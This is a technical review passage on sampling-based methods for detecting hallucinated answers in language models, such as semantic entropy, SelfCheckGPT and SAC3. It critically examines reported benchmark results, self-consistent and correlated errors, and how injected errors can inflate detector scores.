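- P(True) scored 0.698. This method shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether its best answer is true, usually with some marked examples in the prompt.
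- A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, using questions already marked right or wrong, scored 0.687.

The result held up well across models, with an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

Semantic entropy outperformed the trained classifier, even though the classifier can in principle learn to spot any kind of error, including consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this suggests arbitrary errors are a principal category. The evidence is fairly weak, since the classifier is a simple logistic regression trained on 400 questions per set and could have lost because it detected all kinds of error poorly.

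For longer text, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They labelled the 150 extracted claims true or false by hand. Discrete semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also gave the highest accuracy on the remaining claims when the system rejected up to about 20% of all claims. Beyond that, P(True) was slightly ahead. With only 21 people, a few unusual biographies could shift these results.

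### Competition mathematics

In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) tested whether methods that work on biographies also work on mathematics. They used 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. GPT-4o answered each problem five times. The researchers picked one answer at random to check and used the other four as samples.

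GPT-3.5 labelled the answers by matching final answers against human solutions, and human annotators verified every label. Of the 998 answers, 823 had major inaccuracies, 38 had minor ones and 137 were accurate, so the base rate of errors is 86%.

The study's published version, *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026), sets the AIME results beside those for GPT-3's biographies. The random-scorer row below comes from the label counts.

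| Detector | Finding wrong text: biographies | Finding wrong answers: AIME | Finding accurate text: biographies | Finding accurate answers: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scorer | 0.730 | 0.863 | 0.270 | 0.137 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.585 | 0.149 |
| NLI | 0.925 | 0.876 | 0.661 | 0.175 |
| Prompting, GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.741 | 0.243 |
| Prompting, GPT-3.5 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.671 | 0.570 |

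The table doesn't really support the paper's conclusion that the detectors remain good at finding wrong solutions to maths problems but struggle to confirm correct ones. Both AIME columns come from the same ranking of the same answers, read from opposite ends, so a detector that can't find the right answers isn't separating them from the wrong ones. The rarest-word method scores about 0.857 for finding errors on both tasks, which is well above chance on biographies but slightly below it on AIME.

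A second experiment in *SelfCheck-Eval* shows how a high base rate of errors can make precision misleading. The researchers trained several models on logic problems, hoping this would help them judge mathematics. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math, flagged 89% of the wrong solutions but also 91% of the correct ones. Its precision was still 0.86, the same as random flagging would have given, because most of the solutions were wrong.

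The prompting variant with GPT-3.5 is an exception to the general collapse. Its AUC-PR for finding accurate answers fell by only 10 points, while the chance level fell by 13. The paper describes a ceiling of 20% to 38% for the best methods, but this result is far above it. It isn't obvious why GPT-3.5 compared maths solutions so much better than GPT-4o, which did better on biographies.

Some results may also contain copying errors. On AIME, the untrained Gemma model and a fine-tuned Phi-3 have the same scores to two decimal places on all three measures. The same is true of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 under two different prompts. The paper attributes the first match to Gemma's "robust architecture" and the imbalanced dataset, but a mistake in the table seems more likely. The broad drop appears in enough rows that it probably doesn't depend on these matching scores.

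The study also reports that the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the labels fell from 0.78 on biographies to 0.30 on AIME. These figures aren't directly comparable. The biography correlation is for whole passages, where averaging over about eight sentences reduces noise in both the scores and the labels. The AIME correlation is for single answers, 82% of which have the same label.

### Questions about key facts

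ConFactCheck checks an answer by asking new questions about its key facts. Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested it on three sets of short factual questions and on the GPT-3 biographies. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions at temperature 1, and GPT-4.1-mini marked their answers against the reference answers. The table gives AUC-PR for Llama first and Qwen second.

| Test set | ConFactCheck | SelfCheckGPT, prompting | INSIDE |
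|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| WebQA | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| WikiBio | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.90 | not applicable |

Gupta and colleagues point out that ConFactCheck ranks first or second in all eight comparisons. But SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant beats it in four, ties in one and loses in three, even though the ConFactCheck figures come from its best decoding setting. The main argument for ConFactCheck, the newer method, is that it is faster.

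These scores don't show which question set is easiest, because the score from random guessing depends on how often each model makes errors on each set. That score is known only for the biographies, where it is 0.73, and ConFactCheck scores roughly halfway between that and a perfect score. The biographies also test this method differently, because GPT-3 wrote them and Llama or Qwen answered the follow-up questions. The detector was therefore comparing one model's claims with another model's knowledge.

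The temperature used to generate the answer being checked may also matter. Gupta and colleagues generated these answers at temperature 1, Farquhar and colleagues at 0.1, and Manakul and colleagues at 0. An answer generated at a high temperature can be wrong because the model happened to pick an unlikely token, and further samples will usually contradict such an error. Errors that the model still makes at low temperature are likely to be harder to detect by sampling.

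### Small models

HalluScan, the 2026 benchmark by Cherif, gives much weaker results. Its four target models have only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each answered 50 questions from each of three sets using greedy decoding, for 600 answers in total, and a program marked them against the reference answers. The sets were TruthfulQA, which has questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions; Natural Questions, which uses Google queries; and ARC-Challenge, which has hard multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

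With five samples per question, pairwise disagreement had an AUROC of 0.638 over all 600 answers. Asking the model to rate its own claims had an AUROC of 0.688, but Cherif found no statistically significant difference between the two methods across models and question sets.

Pooling the answers makes these figures hard to interpret, because the error rates were 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. A detector that ignored the answers and gave every TruthfulQA question a high score, every Natural Questions question a medium one and every ARC question a low one would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91, well above every real method in the study. The results within each set are more informative. Pairwise disagreement scored 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

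On ARC-Challenge the detector's AUROC was 0.93, but this result depends on only five wrong answers, all from SmolLM2. On SmolLM2's answers alone, the AUROC was 0.78. The higher figure came from comparing SmolLM2's errors with correct answers from the other three models, which can raise a detector's score for telling the models apart. Those three models are small, so it is surprising that they made no mistakes on 50 hard questions. The automatic marking may have accepted some wrong answers.

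Semantic entropy did worst of the sampling methods. Correct answers had higher entropy on average, when they should have had lower, so Cherif reversed the scores and reported an AUROC of 0.527. Without the reversal, it would have been 0.473. Both figures are close to chance, and a user with no marked answers wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

Cherif attributes this to small models settling on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways. If so, the effect should be strongest on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions. But the reversed score there was 0.45, so the original score, 0.55, pointed weakly in the right direction. The reversal helped most on ARC-Challenge, which had only five errors to find.

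### Why the task makes a difference

Short factual questions suit sampling-based detectors because each answer makes one claim, and the program only has to decide whether two claims match. In longer text, two samples can differ without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography and measuring the entropy directly, but one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The entropy would then be high because the model varies the order of the facts, even if it gets them all right, so they split the text into claims and ask about each one. SelfCheckGPT instead scores whole sentences by looking for support anywhere in each sample, but Manakul and colleagues note that a sentence may contain both true and false information.

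Mathematical solutions cause a different problem. *SelfCheck-Eval* points out that two solutions can share most of their reasoning but reach different answers, or look nothing alike and reach the same one. The AIME test compared complete solutions, because mathematical text is hard to split into sentences, so it could miss differences in the answers when the reasoning was similar. Comparing only the final answers, as Wang and colleagues did on school-level problems, avoids this.

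Even a detector that compared final answers perfectly would have trouble with problems as hard as AIME's. Sampling-based detectors work best when the right answer is also the usual one. If GPT-4o solves a problem 30% of the time, an average of 2.8 of the four other samples will contradict a correct answer, so the detector will give that answer a high error score. GPT-4o rarely got AIME problems right, so most of the other samples must often have contradicted its correct answers.

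All of these studies use target models that are older or much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The largest are GPT-3, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o. None of the targets is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The ranking of methods could change with stronger models. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, while semantic entropy stayed about the same. They suggest that P(True) might become more competitive for very capable models on subjects those models handle well.

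## Which errors does sampling miss?

A sampling-based detector only checks whether a model's answers to the same question differ, so it misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently. If a question has only one right answer, disagreement means the model gets it wrong at least some of the time, but agreement doesn't mean the answer is right.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose each sample is wrong with probability *e*, and two independent samples disagree with probability *d*. Whenever two samples disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, *e* + *e*. Therefore

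$$d \le 2e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

The table applies this to four imaginary models asked to name Australia's capital. Each has its own probabilities of answering Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne.

| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Probability of disagreement, *d* | Guaranteed error rate, *d*/2 | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
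| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two models look identical to a detector that only measures disagreement, although one is always right and the other always wrong.

The bound is also loose at the other extreme. If a model never repeats an answer, *d* is 1 and the bound is only 0.5, even though at most one of its answers can be right. A slightly better bound follows because two correct samples always agree. Both are correct with probability (1 − *e*)², so 1 − *d* is at least that large, which gives *e* ≥ 1 − √(1 − *d*). This raises the bound to 0.32 in the first two rows and to 1 for the model that never repeats an answer, but leaves it at 0 when all the samples agree.

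Both bounds describe a model's samples in general and don't identify which answer is wrong. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero but incorrectly in several higher-temperature samples. A detector that compares the correct answer with those samples will flag it as an error. The bounds also fail for questions with several right answers, such as a request to name an American winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics.

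### Programs that behave differently

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the first bound to programs written by LLMs. Programs suit the bound well because a computer can run two of them on the same input and compare the outputs, so no second model is needed to judge whether they mean the same thing.

They define incoherence as the probability that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that a sampled program's output differs from a correct program's. They prove that incoherence is at most twice the error, which is the inequality above with a random input added.

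The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises, 426 tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.6, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs. A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made an error and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where it did.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
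|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Average incoherence | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Average error on tasks with no disagreement | 0.19 | 0.05 |

On MBPP, the guaranteed minimum error rate is half the average incoherence, or 0.06, which is only a fifth of the actual error rate. Even when all ten programs behaved identically, they were wrong on 19% of inputs on average.

Valentin and colleagues' claim that their method never produces false positives holds for tasks but not for individual programs. If one program behaves differently from nine others, the model certainly errs on that task, but the nine may all be correct. The guarantee also requires a task description that allows only one correct behaviour, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous.

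With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased it from 54% to 81%. Some of these gains may come from a change in which tasks are counted. A task is counted only if the sampled programs show an error, so drawing more programs, or more varied ones, adds tasks with occasional errors, which are the easiest to detect. Drawing more programs does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

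### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated mistakes in ordinary question answering. They marked each model's greedy answers right or wrong. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and used an entailment model to compare the meanings. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the wrong greedy answer, and inconsistent if even one differed.

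The study counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

Although the count stays steady, large models may not make the same mistakes as small ones. They may correct some of them, while errors that a small model makes only occasionally become errors that a larger model makes every time. Tan and colleagues don't determine the causes, but mention misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

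They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built two test sets, one with only inconsistent errors and one with only self-consistent errors. The two test sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The detectors included a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The table gives AUROC for one case and the average over all eight combinations of model and question set.

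| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ: inconsistent | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ: self-consistent | Average: inconsistent | Average: self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

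The collapse in semantic entropy's performance is partly a result of how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors. They used the same kind of entailment test, at the same temperature, that semantic entropy uses to group samples. An error whose samples all fall into one group has an entropy of 0 by definition, so it can at best tie with a correct answer. A test set whose errors are all of this kind therefore can't give an AUROC above 0.5. (Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, possibly because the ten samples used to compute the entropy weren't the fifteen used for the labels.) The sorting also inflates semantic entropy's results on the other test set, where every error has at least one sample that disagrees.

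The other detectors are better evidence because they don't compare samples. Of these, average token probability is the most closely tied to the labels, since a model that repeats an answer every time must give it a high probability. P(True) and the probes have no such direct link, and they lose 10 to 14 points on average, which suggests self-consistent errors really are harder to recognise. But a probe trained on the same question set still gets 0.81, so the model's internal vectors contain a usable signal that is missing from its samples.

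*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar failure on a different selection of answers, those a model gave with a confidence of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, compared with 0.686 and 0.732 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Applying the same threshold to right and wrong answers is fairer than selecting only the errors by consistency, but restricting the test to highly confident answers leaves very little disagreement between samples to measure.

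### How many samples make an error consistent?

Whether an error counts as "self-consistent" depends on the number of samples. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability *q*, all *k* samples give that answer with probability $q^k$.

| Probability of the wrong answer | All 5 samples repeat it | All 15 samples repeat it | All 50 samples repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
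| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 61% |

In Tan and colleagues' study, an error that the model makes 95% of the time is almost equally likely to be labeled self-consistent or inconsistent. It would usually be labeled self-consistent with five samples and inconsistent with fifty.

The label also depends on the temperature, since samples usually agree more at lower temperatures. It can change if an entailment model misclassifies just one of 15 paraphrases as having a different meaning.

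There is no sharp boundary between self-consistent and inconsistent errors, and counts from studies with different settings aren't comparable. Drawing more samples turns some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones, but they don't become as easy to detect as the new label suggests. If the model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, about 5% of a large set of samples will contradict it, and many correct answers have that much disagreement too.

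### Consistency and correctness

Changing the prompt is another way to test consistency. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models several versions of the same multiple-choice questions. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, changed or reordered the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text. They counted a model as consistent on a question if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same answer at least 80% of the time.

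A model's overall accuracy can stay stable even when many of its individual answers change. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% right, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across 20 orderings of the options. Yet the model changed its answer to about 60% of the questions at least once.

On TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, most errors were consistent. For example, when asked who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up their bus seat to a white passenger, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks instead of the correct answer, Claudette Colvin. Errors on Med-HALT were mostly inconsistent. Part of this difference could come from how the researchers varied the prompts. They shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, but made a milder change on TruthfulQA, where they only reordered six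 example questions that preceded the real one.

Ganesh and colleagues then asked what detection scores actually separate. For each model, they compared the average score of correct answers with that of incorrect ones, and the average score of consistent answers with that of inconsistent ones. They tested whether each difference held up across the 16 models, using four detectors and three benchmarks. The number of detectors with a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5% level, was:

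| Benchmark | Correct versus incorrect | Consistent versus inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

They conclude that the techniques detect consistency, not correctness. That is too strong, since half of the twelve tests did find a difference between right and wrong answers. The results do fit the idea that disagreement between samples suggests an error, while agreement doesn't establish that an answer is right. Measuring consistency therefore helps distinguish right from wrong answers on Med-HALT, where most errors are inconsistent, but helps much less on TruthfulQA.

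This evidence about sampling is indirect because none of the four detectors draws repeated samples. The one named "SelfCheck" only asks the model whether its answer is correct. The test also measures how reliably the averages differ across models, not how well a score separates individual answers. Sampling can still catch some errors on TruthfulQA, as pairwise disagreement did in Cherif's benchmark.

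More consistent models aren't necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply the same concept across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark performance.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question may expose a mistake that depends on the phrasing. GPT-3.5 repeatedly said no when asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and offered false factors such as 7 and 13, but it correctly said yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

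SAC³, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, works in four steps:

1. An LLM writes ten rewordings of the question and checks that each has the same meaning.
2. The target model answers each reworded question.
3. A second model, called the verifier, can also answer the original and reworded questions.
4. An LLM compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The score is based on the share of pairs that don't match.

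The fourth step compares whole question-answer pairs because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another. For instance, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?"

The table gives AUROC with GPT-3.5 as the target model. Zhang and colleagues used two different verifiers on the last two question sets.

| Answers compared with the original | Prime numbers | US senators | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
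|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, original question | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Target model, reworded questions | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon-7B as verifier | – | – | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco-33B as verifier | – | – | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewording and Guanaco-33B combined | – | – | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The nearly perfect scores on the first two sets are weaker evidence than they seem. Every number in the first set is prime, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves as "No, it is not a prime number". If the model said yes to every reworded question about any number, the detector would separate the right and wrong answers perfectly without any ability to recognise primes. The senator set has the same problem because its correct answer is always no. A fair test would also need composite numbers and senators who did attend the college in question.

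GPT-3.5 itself produced the wrong answers for HotpotQA and NQ-Open, and people labelled them. Rewording improved AUROC by about 7 points on both, a useful gain but much smaller than the 30 to 40 points on the first two sets. Most of the gain came from the first few rewordings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

The results for verifiers are mixed. With Guanaco as the verifier, detection was better than with rewording alone on HotpotQA but worse on NQ-Open. With Falcon, it was worse on NQ-Open than plain sampling from GPT-3.5. A verifier also needs knowledge of the subject. In a test made up entirely of wrong answers about senators, Falcon caught only 21% of them because it refused to answer many of the questions.

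### Checking with another model

Tan and colleagues propose using a second model in a way that takes less compute than sampling new answers from it. They give the second model the question and the target model's answer, and train a probe on the second model's internal vectors. The final error score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the target model. The method needs one pass through the second model and no extra samples, but it requires marked answers for training and access to both models' internal vectors.

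They chose this approach because self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The second probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets.

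Larger verifiers scored higher. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the target model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 when the verifier came from the same family and to 0.845 when it came from the Llama family. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave the target model's probe no weight and scored 0.869. Some of the benefit from large verifiers therefore probably comes from their greater knowledge, not only from their being different from the target model.

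*PROVE* (2026), a detector for answers to questions about medical images, has the same complication. Its AUROC was 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs, so the strength of the verifier must explain part of the difference. But every model did worst when it checked its own output, which suggests that using a different model as the verifier also helps.

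Another option is to measure how improbable the answer is under a second model, as *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes. This also takes only a single pass and requires no training. The paper presents the method as a complement to sampling and does not claim it always does better.

### Errors that models share

A second model can't help if it makes the same mistake. The 9.6% overlap suggests this is rare, but it was measured on one pair of models with a strict definition. If Llama gave the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, the question wouldn't count as an overlap.

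Larger studies have found much more agreement between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

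These figures don't contradict the 9.6%, because they cover only questions that both models get wrong. Suppose a verifier is wrong on a fifth of the target model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of the target model's errors. Two models are also more likely to agree by chance on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A stronger verifier will make fewer mistakes, but those are more likely to match another strong model's mistakes. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, since two good models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

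Picking a verifier that writes differently from the target model may help catch errors that sampling misses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five samples per question. They measured how often two models made the same error beyond what chance would produce, after allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to give. They judged how similar the structure of two models' writing was by how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance.

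Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of questions.

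## Why can injected errors inflate a sampling-based detector's score?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a 2026 paper that introduces the HaluCheck benchmark, lists the usual reasons for inserting errors into text instead of collecting a model's own mistakes. Natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, and expensive to annotate, and they vary from model to model. If a program inserts the error, researchers already know which answer is wrong and which words make it wrong. They can also keep generating new examples, which helps when old ones leak into training data.

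Errors are usually injected by changing a detail in a correct answer. HADES, for instance, consists of altered factual text, and Manakul and colleagues noted in passing that its errors may not resemble a language model's real ones. This matters a great deal for a sampling-based detector because the altered answer didn't come from the model that produces the samples.

### How samples expose an altered answer

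SelfCheckGPT relies on the assumption that a model's samples will be consistent when it has learned a fact and will diverge when it is making something up. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, but after "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions.

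Now suppose a researcher injects an error into the answer about Messi:

1. The researcher takes the correct answer, "footballer", and changes it to "carpenter".
2. The target model answers the original question several times. The alteration isn't in the prompt, so nearly all the samples say "footballer".
3. The detector compares "carpenter" with the samples. Nearly all of them contradict it, so the error score is high.

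This tests only the first assumption. The model could already answer correctly, so the test doesn't show what its samples look like when it gets something wrong.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time. On average, 5% of its samples contradict the correct answer, and at least 95% contradict an injected error, because the wrong samples also contradict it unless they contain the same mistake. Now suppose that on another question the model gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time. On average, only 5% of its samples contradict that natural error, the same share that contradict the correct answer to the first question.

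The table extends this to other cases. It assumes ten independent samples, a detector that counts contradictions without mistakes, and a pool of correct answers that the model gives 95% of the time.

| Wrong answer to detect | Average number of samples that contradict it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Injected, where the model is right 95% of the time | at least 9.5 | 1.00 |
| Natural, model gives it 60% of the time | 4 | 0.98 |
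| Natural, model gives it 80% of the time | 2 | 0.84 |
| Natural, model gives it 95% of the time | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Natural, model gives it every time | 0 | 0.30 |

The last figure is below chance because a few samples contradict the correct answers and none contradict the error. The amount of inflation depends on how often the model repeats its own errors. If most of its mistakes are ones it makes 60% of the time, as in the second row, the detector finds them nearly as easily as injected errors, and there is hardly any inflation.

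### Popular and unpopular wrong answers

The share of samples that contradict an answer is roughly one minus the probability that the model gives that answer. A natural error is therefore harder to detect, because the model has already produced it. If it is the greedy answer, it will often be the most common answer among the samples. An injected error on a question the model knows will usually be rare or absent, so most samples will contradict it.

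Suppose a model says Australia's capital is Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. If the detector checks the model's most common answer, there is no error to find. A researcher can still create one by replacing that answer with "Perth", which every sample will contradict. To get a natural error while still checking the most common answer, the researcher needs a different model. If that model answers Sydney 60% of the time, only 40% of its samples will contradict the error.

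Detecting injected errors thus depends on whether the model gives the right answer more often than a falsehood someone else chose. This is close to a two-option multiple-choice question. A knowledgeable model will do well on it, even if its samples would not reveal its own mistakes.

As models improve, a detector's scores on injected errors and on the model's own errors could move in opposite directions. A more accurate model answers more questions correctly, so its samples should contradict more of the injected errors. But Tan and colleagues found that as models grew, self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors. A developer who tested only on injected errors might then conclude that the detector was improving when it was getting worse at catching the model's own errors.

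Injecting errors doesn't help the detector on questions the model can't answer. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, the model says Sydney 95% of the time and Canberra 5%. If the correct answer in the test set is "Canberra" and the injected error is "Perth", about 95% of the samples contradict "Canberra" and all of them contradict "Perth". Over many questions like this, ten samples give an AUROC of only about 0.70. If the injected error is "Sydney", the detector will nearly always rank the wrong answer as more reliable. Test sets whose correct answers come from reference books or another model can contain many such questions. Choosing only answers that the target model got right removes most of these questions, which makes inflation more likely.

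Injected errors are the right test for some uses, such as using a language model to check documents that people wrote. The model didn't make the errors in those documents, so the test should measure whether it can give the correct facts.

### How the mix of errors sets the AUROC

Most test sets contain several kinds of error, and AUROC combines them in a simple way. Suppose the detector compares all the errors with the same pool of correct answers. A randomly chosen error is of kind *k* with probability $w_k$, the share of the errors that are of that kind. The chance that it gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer is then the average of the chances for each kind, weighted by those shares:

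$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

Ties count as half on both sides, so they don't affect the rule.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions in SciQ, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. With those two figures, the rule gives:

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | AUROC over all errors |
|---|---|
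| 0% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.54 |

This comparison is an illustration rather than a result, because the rule requires both test sets to contain the same correct answers. These two had equal numbers of correct answers, but they may not have been the same ones. The way Tan and colleagues sorted the errors also widened the gap between the two figures. Still, the same detector can look good or nearly useless depending only on which errors the test set contains.

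The shares vary in practice. Ganesh and colleagues found that Wiki-FACTOR had plenty of both kinds of error, which puts it between TruthfulQA and Med-HALT. *The Detectability Gap*, a 2026 study, sorts errors by whether they recur when only the random seed changes, calling the repeated ones "ghosts" and the varying ones "flickering". Ghosts were harder to detect, both from agreement across seeds and from a signal within a single generation. The share of each kind depended on the model, and the same prompt could produce a ghost in one model and a flickering error in another. An AUROC measured on one model therefore may not apply to another, even if the detector handles each kind of error equally well in both models.

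Under the rule, injected errors count as one more kind of error. Suppose half of a model's natural errors are self-consistent, so the AUROC on natural errors is 0.67, as in the table. To enlarge the test set, a researcher adds as many injected errors as natural ones, and the detector separates the injected errors perfectly from the correct answers. The AUROC rises to about 0.84, although the detector is no better at finding the model's own mistakes.

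Recall at a fixed threshold follows the same rule, since it is also an average over errors. Precision and AUC-PR do not, because they also depend on the number of correct answers.

### When an injected test gives exactly 0.5

Injection can also make a useful detector look worthless if the detector uses a question-level score, such as semantic entropy.

Suppose a test set contains every question twice, once with a correct answer and once with an altered copy of it. A question-level score is the same for both. With *n* questions there are *n* errors and *n* correct answers, which makes *n*² pairs for the AUROC:

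- Each error ties with its own correct twin. There are *n* such pairs, and each counts as ½.
- Any two different questions give two more pairs, the error from the first with the correct answer from the second, and the reverse. If one question has the higher score, one of these pairs counts as 1 and the other as 0. If the scores are equal, both count as ½. The two pairs add up to 1 either way.

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to choose two different questions, so

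$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\frac{n}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}}{n^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Any question-level score gets exactly 0.5 on a paired test, regardless of the model or the number of samples. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 when Farquhar and colleagues tested it on models' own answers, but it would get 0.5 on a paired test with the same models and questions.

The proof assumes that each question appears with both its correct and its altered answer, and that the samples are the same for both. If questions are instead randomly assigned to have either a correct or an altered answer, the AUROC is 0.5 only on average, and it will probably be higher if the altered answers happen to belong to harder questions. The AUROC can also rise if the software counts the answer being checked as one of the samples. Five matching samples have an entropy of 0, but replacing one with an altered answer splits them into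 groups of four and one, which raises the discrete entropy to 0.50 nats.

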